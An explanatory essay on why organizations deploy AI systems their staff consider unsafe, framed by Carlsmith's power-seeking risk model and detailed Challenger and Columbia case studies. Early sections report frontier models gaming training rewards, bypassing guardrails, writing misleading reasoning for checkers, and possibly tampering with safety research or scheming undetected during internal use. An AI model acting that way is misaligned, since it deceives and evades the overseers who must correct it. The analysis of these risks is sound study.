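# Why organizations deploy risky AI systems that their own staff doubt

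## The claim about organizations, and the terms needed to test it

Organizations sometimes deploy a dangerous technology even though some of their own engineers, testers or managers think it is unsafe. The best-known examples come from spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power, where inquiries and sociologists have studied the records in detail. The companies that build the most capable AI systems may now do the same. This matters for catastrophic risk because a well-known argument for that risk depends on people choosing, at some point, to use an unsafe system. A company with safety staff, test results and a great deal to lose has good reasons to stop at that point, but whether it does depends partly on what happens to its staff's doubts.

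Such doubts became public at two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news story, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at gaming the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Another is that researchers used to read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it should not, but the most advanced models show less of that reasoning or write misleading reasoning for whoever is checking.

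Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem can be fixed, some would keep future models inside the companies, and some would stop training new ones altogether. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks are, and researchers told Mills they feared that profit would take priority. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

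This is decent evidence that serious doubt exists and weak evidence about how common it is. The sources are anonymous, nobody polled the staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The doubts predate November. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source in August on "real concern internally" among researchers. Company leaders don't sound complacent in public either, though they can mean what they say and still approve the next launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

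### Why anyone would deploy an unsafe system

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument for catastrophe, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argues that capable AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would have reason to gather power, and that such systems may be much easier to build than safe ones. People will deploy some of them anyway because they are useful and behave well in tests, and if enough of them then seek power, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. Carlsmith put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

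It is not obvious why anyone would deploy an AI system that is going to seek power, and Carlsmith gives this step its own section. Unsafe products tend to be bad products, and failures bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, airports would be empty and there would be few crashes after the first ones. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith made the same point with a cleaning robot that kills its owner's cat on the first day. The maker would notice, or recall the robot, and the problem would end there.

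Carlsmith splits the decision into what the decision makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. His model is a simple comparison of expected values, which one can write like this:

$$(1-p)\,G + p\,(g - C) > A$$

Here *p* is the decision makers' estimate of the probability that the system will seek power in ways nobody intended. *G* is the benefit if it doesn't, and *g* is the benefit if it does, since a product can earn money for a good while before it goes wrong. *C* is the harm the decision makers count, and *A* is the value of the best alternative, such as more testing, a redesign or scrapping the project. They deploy the system if the left side is larger.

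Each term can be wrong independently of the others. Weak tests lower *p*, and so does a system that has learned to behave well while people are watching. *G* includes prestige, national power, cures for diseases and the excitement of discovery, as well as profit. *C* is usually too small, because a company does not pay for most of the harm it might do to others. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system would earn $1 billion if it behaved well, but would earn nothing and do $1 trillion of damage if it did not, and that the alternative is worth zero. Somebody who counted all the damage would refuse to deploy it at any *p* above about 0.1 percent. A company that expected to bear only $20 billion of the damage (roughly Carlsmith's figure for Boeing's direct costs after the 737 MAX crashes) would accept a risk of nearly 5 percent.

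Competition mainly affects *A*. Waiting is worth less if a rival may launch first, and safety work takes time away from making the system more capable. When one company takes a shortcut, the next has a reason to do the same. With enough companies, some will be overconfident or reckless even if most are careful, and this puts pressure on the careful ones.

Carlsmith worries about systems that have proved useful, rather than visibly broken ones, which nobody wants. He imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and find that they can design vaccines and win elections. Somebody would let the chimpanzees do these things. He also doubts that early accidents would be enough to stop people from using such systems. He thinks that at some stage basically all the reasonably cautious actors may know that certain systems are prone to seek power, and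 the systems will be in use anyway.

Carlsmith himself raises a good objection to this argument. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a lot from being first, yet safety standards have not collapsed across the industry, possibly because regulation, liability and the market keep minimum standards high. Whether the same will hold for AI is an empirical question that his model cannot settle.

Carlsmith's model also treats decision makers as one mind "for simplicity", although Carlsmith says that real ones will differ in their beliefs and in how they weigh costs. A company has no single *p*. The tester who watched the AI system break its restrictions has one estimate, the manager who read the tester's summary has another, and the executive who approves the launch may have a third. The claim about organizations concerns how these estimates interact.

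### Three routes to a bad deployment

A company can end up using a dangerous system because nobody there sees the danger. It can also do so after a lost warning, when somebody sees the danger but the warning stops at a middle manager, arrives as one line in a long document, or reaches the top and doesn't convince the people there. In a knowing choice, the people who decide understand and believe the warning but proceed anyway. In the model, a lost warning leaves the decision maker's *p* far below the tester's, while in a knowing choice the decision maker's *p* is high and the launch still looks worthwhile.

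The claim about organizations concerns warnings that get lost and decisions to launch despite a warning. It doesn't cover dangers that nobody sees, because those are a problem for the science of testing and reorganizing the company would do little about them. Better reporting lines help when a warning gets lost, but they don't stop an executive who has read the warning and prefers to launch. To prevent that, someone else needs the power to refuse, or the consequences of going ahead have to change.

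Telling the two apart is hard because people who override an objection often believe they are right. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point in applying the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the 1986 *Challenger* launch to AI companies. In Vaughan's account, the managers and engineers who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe, and their organization kept giving them reasons to think so. An override in the record therefore does not prove that someone made a knowing choice.

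An organization can also knowingly deploy a risky system for reasons other than greed. Carlsmith's list of motives includes wanting to stop someone else from deploying a comparable system first. An executive may accept a risk because they think a rival would be more careless. They may be right, but every company in a race can make the same argument.

The terms below recur in the cases. Several come from the study of industrial accidents, others from psychology and economics.

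| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Putting an AI system to real use, including use inside the company that built it | A restaurant cooks staff meals on a new stove before any customer eats from it |
| Production pressure | The pull of schedules, budgets and rivals on people who must also judge safety | A roofer who is a week behind keeps working in a high wind |
| Normalization of deviance | The process by which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed | A driver ignores the brake warning light for a year because the car has always stopped |
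| Structural secrecy | The loss of safety information through division of labour and reporting lines, without anyone meaning to hide it | A night nurse writes down an allergy on a form that never reaches the pharmacy |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when several people could act | Every tenant smells gas on the stairs and assumes a neighbour has phoned |
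| Sunk cost | Money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover | The price of a cinema ticket, once the film has turned out to be dull |
| Escalation of commitment | Putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it | A car owner pays for a third gearbox because the first two cost so much |
| Amoral calculator | The picture of an organization that knowingly weighs harm against gain and chooses the gain | A landlord works out that a fire escape costs more than the likely claims, and does not build one |
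| Burden of proof | Whether a launch needs proof that it is safe, or a halt needs proof that it is unsafe | One parent keeps a child off the ice until somebody has measured it; another waits for a crack |
| Decision rights | The rules that say who may approve, stop or restart an activity | Any passenger may pull a train's emergency brake, but only the crew may restart the train |
| Override | A decision to go ahead against a recorded safety objection | A builder pours concrete after the surveyor has written that the ground is too wet |

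Structural secrecy and diffusion of responsibility cause warnings to be lost. The amoral calculator theory explains knowing choices, and Barkett and colleagues think it is popular partly because it reassures good people that they need not worry if bad people caused the disaster. Production pressure can cause either problem, by leading an executive to knowingly accept a risk or a tester to leave a worry out of the summary.

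The burden of proof matters because evidence about AI systems is so often inconclusive. When tests don't establish whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI companies the burden has already shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. They offer no inside evidence for this, and they concede that the public evidence, such as departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by looking at what prompts companies to change their rules. Companies that are learning should change them when new safety information arrives, while companies whose standards are slipping should loosen them when a competitor moves.

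### Why use inside the company counts

Much of the staff debate in Mills's story is about whether to keep the strongest models in-house, which is a decision about where to deploy them rather than whether to deploy them.

Carlsmith treats deployment as the point at which a system leaves the test environment and gains real influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions. A model that writes a company's software has passed that point, whether or not the public can buy it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) similarly defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Such a system is doing work and producing value, unlike one still under development.

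This already happens on a large scale. In August, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic heavily used a model it had no plans to release for coding, generating data and work in which the model acts with some independence. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell, so the lack of a release doesn't indicate that it judged this one too dangerous. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model may never be used outside the company that built it.

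Internal use can be riskier than a public launch in some respects. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. An internal system may also have access to private code and permission to start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot gets. Outsiders see very little of internal use, so it gets no user complaints, independent testing or press reviews. However, the users are known employees and the company controls the environment, which removes much of the danger from malicious customers but not the danger from the model itself. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview considers the possibility that a model with wide access inside an organization tampers with that organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. *AI Behind Closed Doors*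 (2025) also warns of internal systems that scheme undetected while they help to build their successors.

The law only partly covers internal use. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But the law also requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper observe that the statute doesn't define how much use is extensive. They also note that people with doubts can object before a public launch because it has a date, whereas internal use may grow from a few experiments into something the whole company relies on without anyone ever meeting to approve it.

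Deciding to test a model is separate from deciding to deploy it, but a test can lead to what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment", in which the system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence nobody meant to give it.

### Five questions for each case

Doubt alone proves little. Any large organization has somebody who thinks the next launch is a mistake, and after a disaster that person is easy to find. The claim needs more than a doubter and a bad outcome, and five questions bring out the rest:

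1. Who doubted that the system was safe?
2. What did they know at the time?
3. Who made the decision?
4. What had the decision maker been told?
5. What would a halt have cost, and whom?

The first two distinguish a warning backed by evidence from a hunch that happened to come true. The next two distinguish a lost warning from a knowing choice, as far as records allow, since it is easier to establish what someone heard than what they believed. How much the organization stood to lose by stopping shows how strong the pressure was. If it would have lost little and went ahead anyway, production pressure is a poor explanation, and habit or misjudgment is a better one. An organization that stopped even though stopping would be ruinous is evidence against the strong form of the claim.

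Mills's story answers these questions only in part. It does not name the researchers and employees who have doubts, and it describes what they know only in general terms, as failures of control in tests and models that hide their reasoning. The companies' leaders speak publicly of similar dangers, so they have heard some version of the warning, but it is not public which test results they have seen. The story describes a debate about future releases, so there is no decision yet to judge, and it gives no figure for what holding back would cost.

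Older cases have much fuller answers because a disaster brings in investigators who can demand the documents. This also biases the record toward failures. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases for the quality of the record, and say that such cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. A launch that somebody stopped in time usually leads to no inquiry, so cases where the doubters won are easy to miss and worth looking for.

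## Challenger, 1986: how NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint low on the right booster, where the seals had failed and let hot gas out. NASA and Thiokol had been finding damage to these seals since 1981 and had repeatedly decided before flights that it was acceptable.

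Few industrial decisions are as well documented as the decision to launch Challenger. The Commission could demand every document about the boosters, and more than 122,000 pages later went to the National Archives. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes working on them for years. Vaughan first thought that NASA's managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule, but came to believe that they had followed the rules and made a mistake.

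### What the seals did

Each booster consisted of four steel cases full of solid fuel, stacked end to end. Crews joined the cases at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between them field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint, with putty in front to shield them from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

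In a 1977 test, the joint did not behave as planned. Pressure bent its metal parts away from each other, so the gap widened just when the rings had to seal it. A ring could keep the joint tight only if it sprang back fast enough to follow the metal. The Commission found that engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, wanted a redesign, while Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems.

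Two kinds of damage turned up in flight. In erosion, hot gas burned away part of a ring, often because a narrow jet had come through a hole in the putty. A ring that had already sealed could lose a little rubber this way and still hold. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it had sealed and left soot behind the ring. Blow-by was more worrying because the gas was eroding the ring while it was still moving into place. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described this as a race between the erosion and the sealing.

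### How the acceptable damage grew

The table lists the main steps. The nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster, was shaped differently from the field joints but also relied on two rings.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned off a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | By calculation, no ring could lose more than 0.090 inches, and one with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
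| 51-C, January 1985 | Blow-by in field joints on both boosters, and heat damage to a secondary ring | The exposure was short, and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and made the test stronger |

Vaughan found the same five steps behind these decisions. A shuttle came back with damage that signaled danger. Officials acknowledged the danger in writing, engineers reviewed the evidence, and engineers and managers together formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and if it returned safely, that acceptance became a precedent for the next one.

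After flight 41-B, the whole cycle took about two months. Thiokol filed a problem report on the burned rings, and Marshall gave it a tracking number. Thiokol's engineers then calculated the maximum possible erosion and compared it with the laboratory test. At NASA's top-level review on 30 March 1984, officials agreed to fly the next mission, accepting that some erosion might occur. That mission, 41-C, lifted off a week later and also came back with heat damage.

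The original standard allowed no damage. The new one allowed 0.090 inches, about 5 percent less than the most damage at which the test ring had been shown to work. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, agreed when a member of the Commission suggested that his criteria for flight had allowed more damage as the damage increased.

The primary ring on flight 51-B lost nearly twice the supposed maximum, which should have shaken confidence in the calculation. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the ring on 51-B had never been capable of sealing and had passed its leak test only because the pressure was too low, while the field joints were already getting the stronger test. He said the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed. Ride's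 point still seems right, because Mulloy's explanation accounted for one bad ring but left the field joints relying on much the same reasoning as before.

The engineers had some reasons to feel reassured. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes the signals they received as mixed, weak or routine. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, which made a repair look successful. The cold before 51-C looked like a freak event that wouldn't happen again. By mid-1985 erosion was routine, and engineers could explain why. They had raised the air pressure in the leak test to make sure that the rings sat properly, and the air blew holes in the putty that let more hot gas through. They therefore expected more erosion, and seeing it suggested that they understood the joint.

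Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's continued flights with a known fault to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger look safer. Vaughan objects that the engineers relied on calculations and tests as well as luck. But the engineers adjusted their calculations to fit each new surprise, and much of their evidence that an adjustment was right came from successful flights.

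### Where the warnings stopped

Before every launch, papers went through four levels of review: the contractors, the project managers at Marshall and other centres, the manager of the whole shuttle programme in Houston, and NASA headquarters. Vaughan found that thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the bottom had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Everybody knew that the rings were getting burned, but the doubts and contradictory data dropped out on the way up and only the conclusion was left, a process Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

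After the cold flight of January 1985, for instance, Mulloy gave his superiors at Marshall an 18-page briefing warning that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. By the headquarters review later in February, the briefing had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart called the risk acceptable partly because there was a second ring. Yet since December 1982, NASA's official list of critical parts had treated the primary ring as a single point of failure because the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Managers still believed the secondary ring would work as a backup in nearly all cases.

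A clerical error removed another warning. After 51-B, Mulloy had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, a formal status for serious unsolved problems, and he waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the file on seal erosion, although the company was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to". Mulloy said he rejected the request, but the people who ran the tracking system had already marked the problem as closed, so it was not listed as an open constraint in the review for *Challenger*'s launch.

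Division of labour does not fully explain why the flights continued, because NASA headquarters had much of the information. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of seal damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters accepted that conclusion. The Commission later judged that this briefing alone contained enough detail to require a repair before the next flight.

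### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, or about −5°C. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed. They prepared charts, some handwritten, and at 8.45 that evening joined a conference call with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida.

Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the rings would take longer to seal. His main evidence was flight 51-C, on which the seals had been at 53°F (12°C) and he had found grease behind them as black as coal. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had far more soot, but he had no other data.

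Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. The Commission asked him about a remark that NASA would have to wait until April. Mulloy said he might have used some of those words to argue that a 53-degree limit could force such a wait, but he doubted that the people in Utah had heard them.

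Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

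At about 11 o'clock Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. The managers had reasoned that the primary ring could withstand losing three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far, and the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. All the sites had muted their lines during the break, so NASA's officials had not heard Thompson and Boisjoly object.

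### How the burden of proof changed sides

Lund explained his reversal to the Commission. He had always had to defend his position that the boosters were ready to fly, and that night he was trying to show the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He added that he should have noticed the switch but only did so days later. Boisjoly had the same impression of the meeting.

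The switch decided the outcome because the evidence was incomplete. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data about the seals would have been a reason to wait, but Kilminster could now use it to help argue for launching. The engineers could not have met the new standard. Feynman pointed out that five of the boosters' six field joints held the next morning, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

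NASA's managers remembered the call differently. Hardy thought it was much like other technical reviews, with hard questions and nobody prevented from speaking. Mulloy denied that he had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. But a few hours later, NASA also went ahead despite doubts from Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch pad might strike the vehicle, and its representative said the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a caution rather than an objection. The Commission found that Rockwell's wording was ambiguous and that the ice played no part in the accident. It nevertheless concluded that NASA had appeared to want proof that launching was dangerous, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe.

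### What the temperature record showed

The people on the call had better evidence than they used. They compared the temperatures of flights on which the seals had suffered damage, and since these ranged from 53°F to 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter much. They left out the flights without damage. With those included, the Commission got a very different picture of the field joints:

| Seal temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
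|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the twenty warmer flights tells us nothing, because its boosters sank before anybody could inspect them. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven would have been

$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4} = \frac{35}{8855} \approx 0.4\%$$

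All four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test on the field joints, which itself caused erosion, so the test may explain some of their damage. But temperature still seems to matter among the 15 flights with the higher pressure. All four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones, and the same calculation gives about 1 percent. The line between cold and warm was chosen after the fact, so these figures somewhat overstate the case. They are still much better evidence than the comparison of one cold flight with one warm flight on which the discussion centered.

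Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this simple count. Vaughan quotes Boisjoly as saying there was "no scramble to get temperature data" after the cold flight in 1985, because nobody expected such weather again.

Engineers could not calculate the probability of a disaster from the flight record. Cold flights had damaged the seals, but every shuttle had returned safely, and *Challenger* was to launch with its seals at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. Laboratory tests were also inconclusive. In one from 1985, Thiokol's engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart as the joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. A booster needs its seals within a fraction of a second, so the ring was too slow even at 75°F, a temperature at which shuttles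 had flown safely. In a real joint, gas pressure also helps push the ring into place. Mulloy cited two tests with pressurized gas in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a test device, not an actual joint.

On the morning of the launch, an ice crew measured the boosters' surface temperature with an infrared thermometer. The readings were about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, which later failed. The crew did not report the readings, because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

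### A gamble or a mistake?

On the amoral calculator account, NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous and took the risk to protect the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission took the milder view that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Much of the dispute is about whether they knew or only should have known.

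There is plenty of evidence of pressure and warnings. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a service that would largely pay for itself, so its funding depended on frequent flights. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the company could lose a flight, and lives, if it did not put a team to work on the seals. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report on the team's lack of support with the word "HELP!" The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the private discussion. The Online Ethics Center reports that he described Mason as pressing for the launch.

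Vaughan answers that the managers' behaviour makes little sense as a gamble. The engineers who opposed the launch had produced the earlier analyses that called the seals an acceptable risk. They had also once won a two-month delay, which suggests NASA would stop for an argument it found convincing. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. According to Vaughan, some of the others favoured it. This need not contradict Boisjoly, who said that nobody spoke up for the launch at the time but acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

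Vaughan's best evidence is that NASA could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected temperatures between 40°F and 50°F. In an earlier call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later. In terms of Carlsmith's model, waiting was worth almost as much as a successful launch, so anybody who saw a serious risk of losing the shuttle had strong reason to wait a few hours. But the afternoon would still have been colder than 53°F, and Mulloy seems to have worried less about one delay than about a rule that could ground the shuttle on many winter days. Schedule pressure could have affected his judgment in this way without him ever thinking he was risking the crew.

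Some of Vaughan's other points are less persuasive. Vaughan argues that "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo was a standard bureaucratic category that applied to hundreds of shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which is not standard bureaucratic wording. It is also unclear whether NASA followed all its rules. Vaughan shows that a waiver was a signed record of an extra review, not a way of brushing the problem aside, as the Commission had thought. But under Marshall's own definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur on the next flight, and everyone expected more erosion. NASA's rules also required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme manager, who never heard of this one.

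The two accounts may fit different parts of the story. Vaughan's fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well, when even Boisjoly was comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. But on the night before the launch, four Thiokol managers heard a direct objection from the people who knew the seals best and overrode it after their customer, NASA, complained. They may well have believed that the launch was safe, as Lund's testimony suggests. The failure of communication was within NASA. Mulloy phoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the argument about the seals. He considered it a matter for his own level that had been resolved. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

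### What each account implies about remedies

Vaughan thinks that punishing or replacing managers, or increasing the penalties for their successors, would achieve little, because new people in the same jobs would face the same budgets, schedules and precedents. Those remedies would make more sense if managers knowingly gambled. In a 1996 book on the case, seven years before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, Vaughan warned that NASA was under financial strain again and that the flawed system would produce another accident. Vaughan would start with the leaders who set an organization's goals and resources, then address its culture and the way it handles signals of danger. The history of the seals also suggests the simpler precaution of comparing each new exception with the original standard as well as with the last exception.

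Better reporting would have helped only if senior officials were willing to act on what they heard. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known of the recommendation against it, but that was easy to say after the disaster. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, did learn at 5 o'clock that morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed a launch below 53°F. He saw Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch, took the issue as settled and told nobody higher up.

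Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's account too, complaining that the draft she sent to the people involved made them sound like puppets. He had a point, since he and Thompson worked in the same culture as everyone else and still fought the decision. Ebeling, who shared their concerns but did not confront the managers that night, said ten years later that he should have done more. Yet Boisjoly never disputed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. He told the Commission that he had made his case and saw no point in doing anything further.

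## NASA after Columbia: safety engineers with formal power

The accident Vaughan had warned of came on 1 February 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas while returning from orbit, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as much as its hardware, and called for engineers outside the shuttle programme to have formal power over its safety standards. NASA adopted a version of this idea, and in 2006 and 2024 it had to decide what to do when engineers doubted a spacecraft meant to carry people.

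### The foam and the missing pictures

*Columbia* had suffered the fatal damage 16 days earlier, during launch. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com news story, a chunk of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the left wing 81.7 seconds after liftoff and made a hole in it. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got in through the hole and destroyed the wing from the inside.

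NASA's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. Foam came off on the first flight in 1981 and on most flights after it, and shuttles returned with chipped heat tiles that technicians replaced before the next launch. Managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance problem, another case of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan had found with the O-rings. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but let two more shuttles, the second of them *Columbia*, fly before it was due.

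Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but the film didn't show how much damage it had done. They tried three times, through informal channels, to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The manager who led the mission team asked who needed the pictures, found nobody who called them a firm requirement, and ended an effort that the Defense Department had already begun. The burden of proof had again fallen on the people with doubts, who needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, while managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. The board thought that if NASA had understood the damage early on, a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible.

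### Why the reforms after Challenger had not lasted

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the Columbia investigation board found that this office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centers. Those staff still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check, so a program could in effect decide how much scrutiny it received.

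Money and time also became tight again. Warwick, covering the board's findings for the aviation site FlightGlobal, reported that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40 percent in the 1990s. By 2002 NASA was working to complete the core of the International Space Station by a fixed date in February 2004, and managers had a screen saver that counted down to it.

The board said it had "no confidence" that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on renewed vigilance alone. Many of the 87 missions that returned safely between the Challenger and Columbia accidents had shed foam. Some of them were probably luckier than NASA realized, so their safe return is limited evidence that vigilance can last.

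### An authority outside the programme

In a recommendation reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the board called for an independent technical authority. The authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly when something does not meet a standard. It would also run the hazard reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

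Each of these powers addressed a problem in the two accidents. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Before *Challenger*, Mulloy both ran the booster project and waived the launch constraint on it. Under the board's plan, somebody with no launch date to meet would have decided whether to waive it. The power to say what counts as an anomaly matters because that label starts a formal process. The shuttle programme had not labelled the foam strike of October 2002 an anomaly, so nobody had to resolve the problem before the next flight.

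The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the new authority before flying the shuttle again, and asked it to report its progress to Congress every year. NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated decisions to named specialists in each field. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's centers. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. The health authority, for example, manages the limits on astronauts' exposure to hazards such as radiation.

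Programme managers and technical authorities report through separate lines that both end at the administrator. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the next level up. The technical authorities are therefore independent of the programmes but not of NASA's leadership, which answers to the White House and Congress for schedules and budgets as well as safety.

### Launching Discovery over two objections, 2006

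The shuttle flew once in 2005 and again lost a large piece of foam. NASA removed the long strip of foam that the piece had broken from, but the tank still had 37 smaller foam pieces, called ice-frost ramps, covering the brackets that held pipes and cables. Engineers disagreed about whether to redesign the ramps before the next flight, *Discovery*'s STS-121 mission. According to SpaceNews, Griffin ended the deadlock in April 2006 by deciding to fly with the existing ramps and introduce a better design within several flights.

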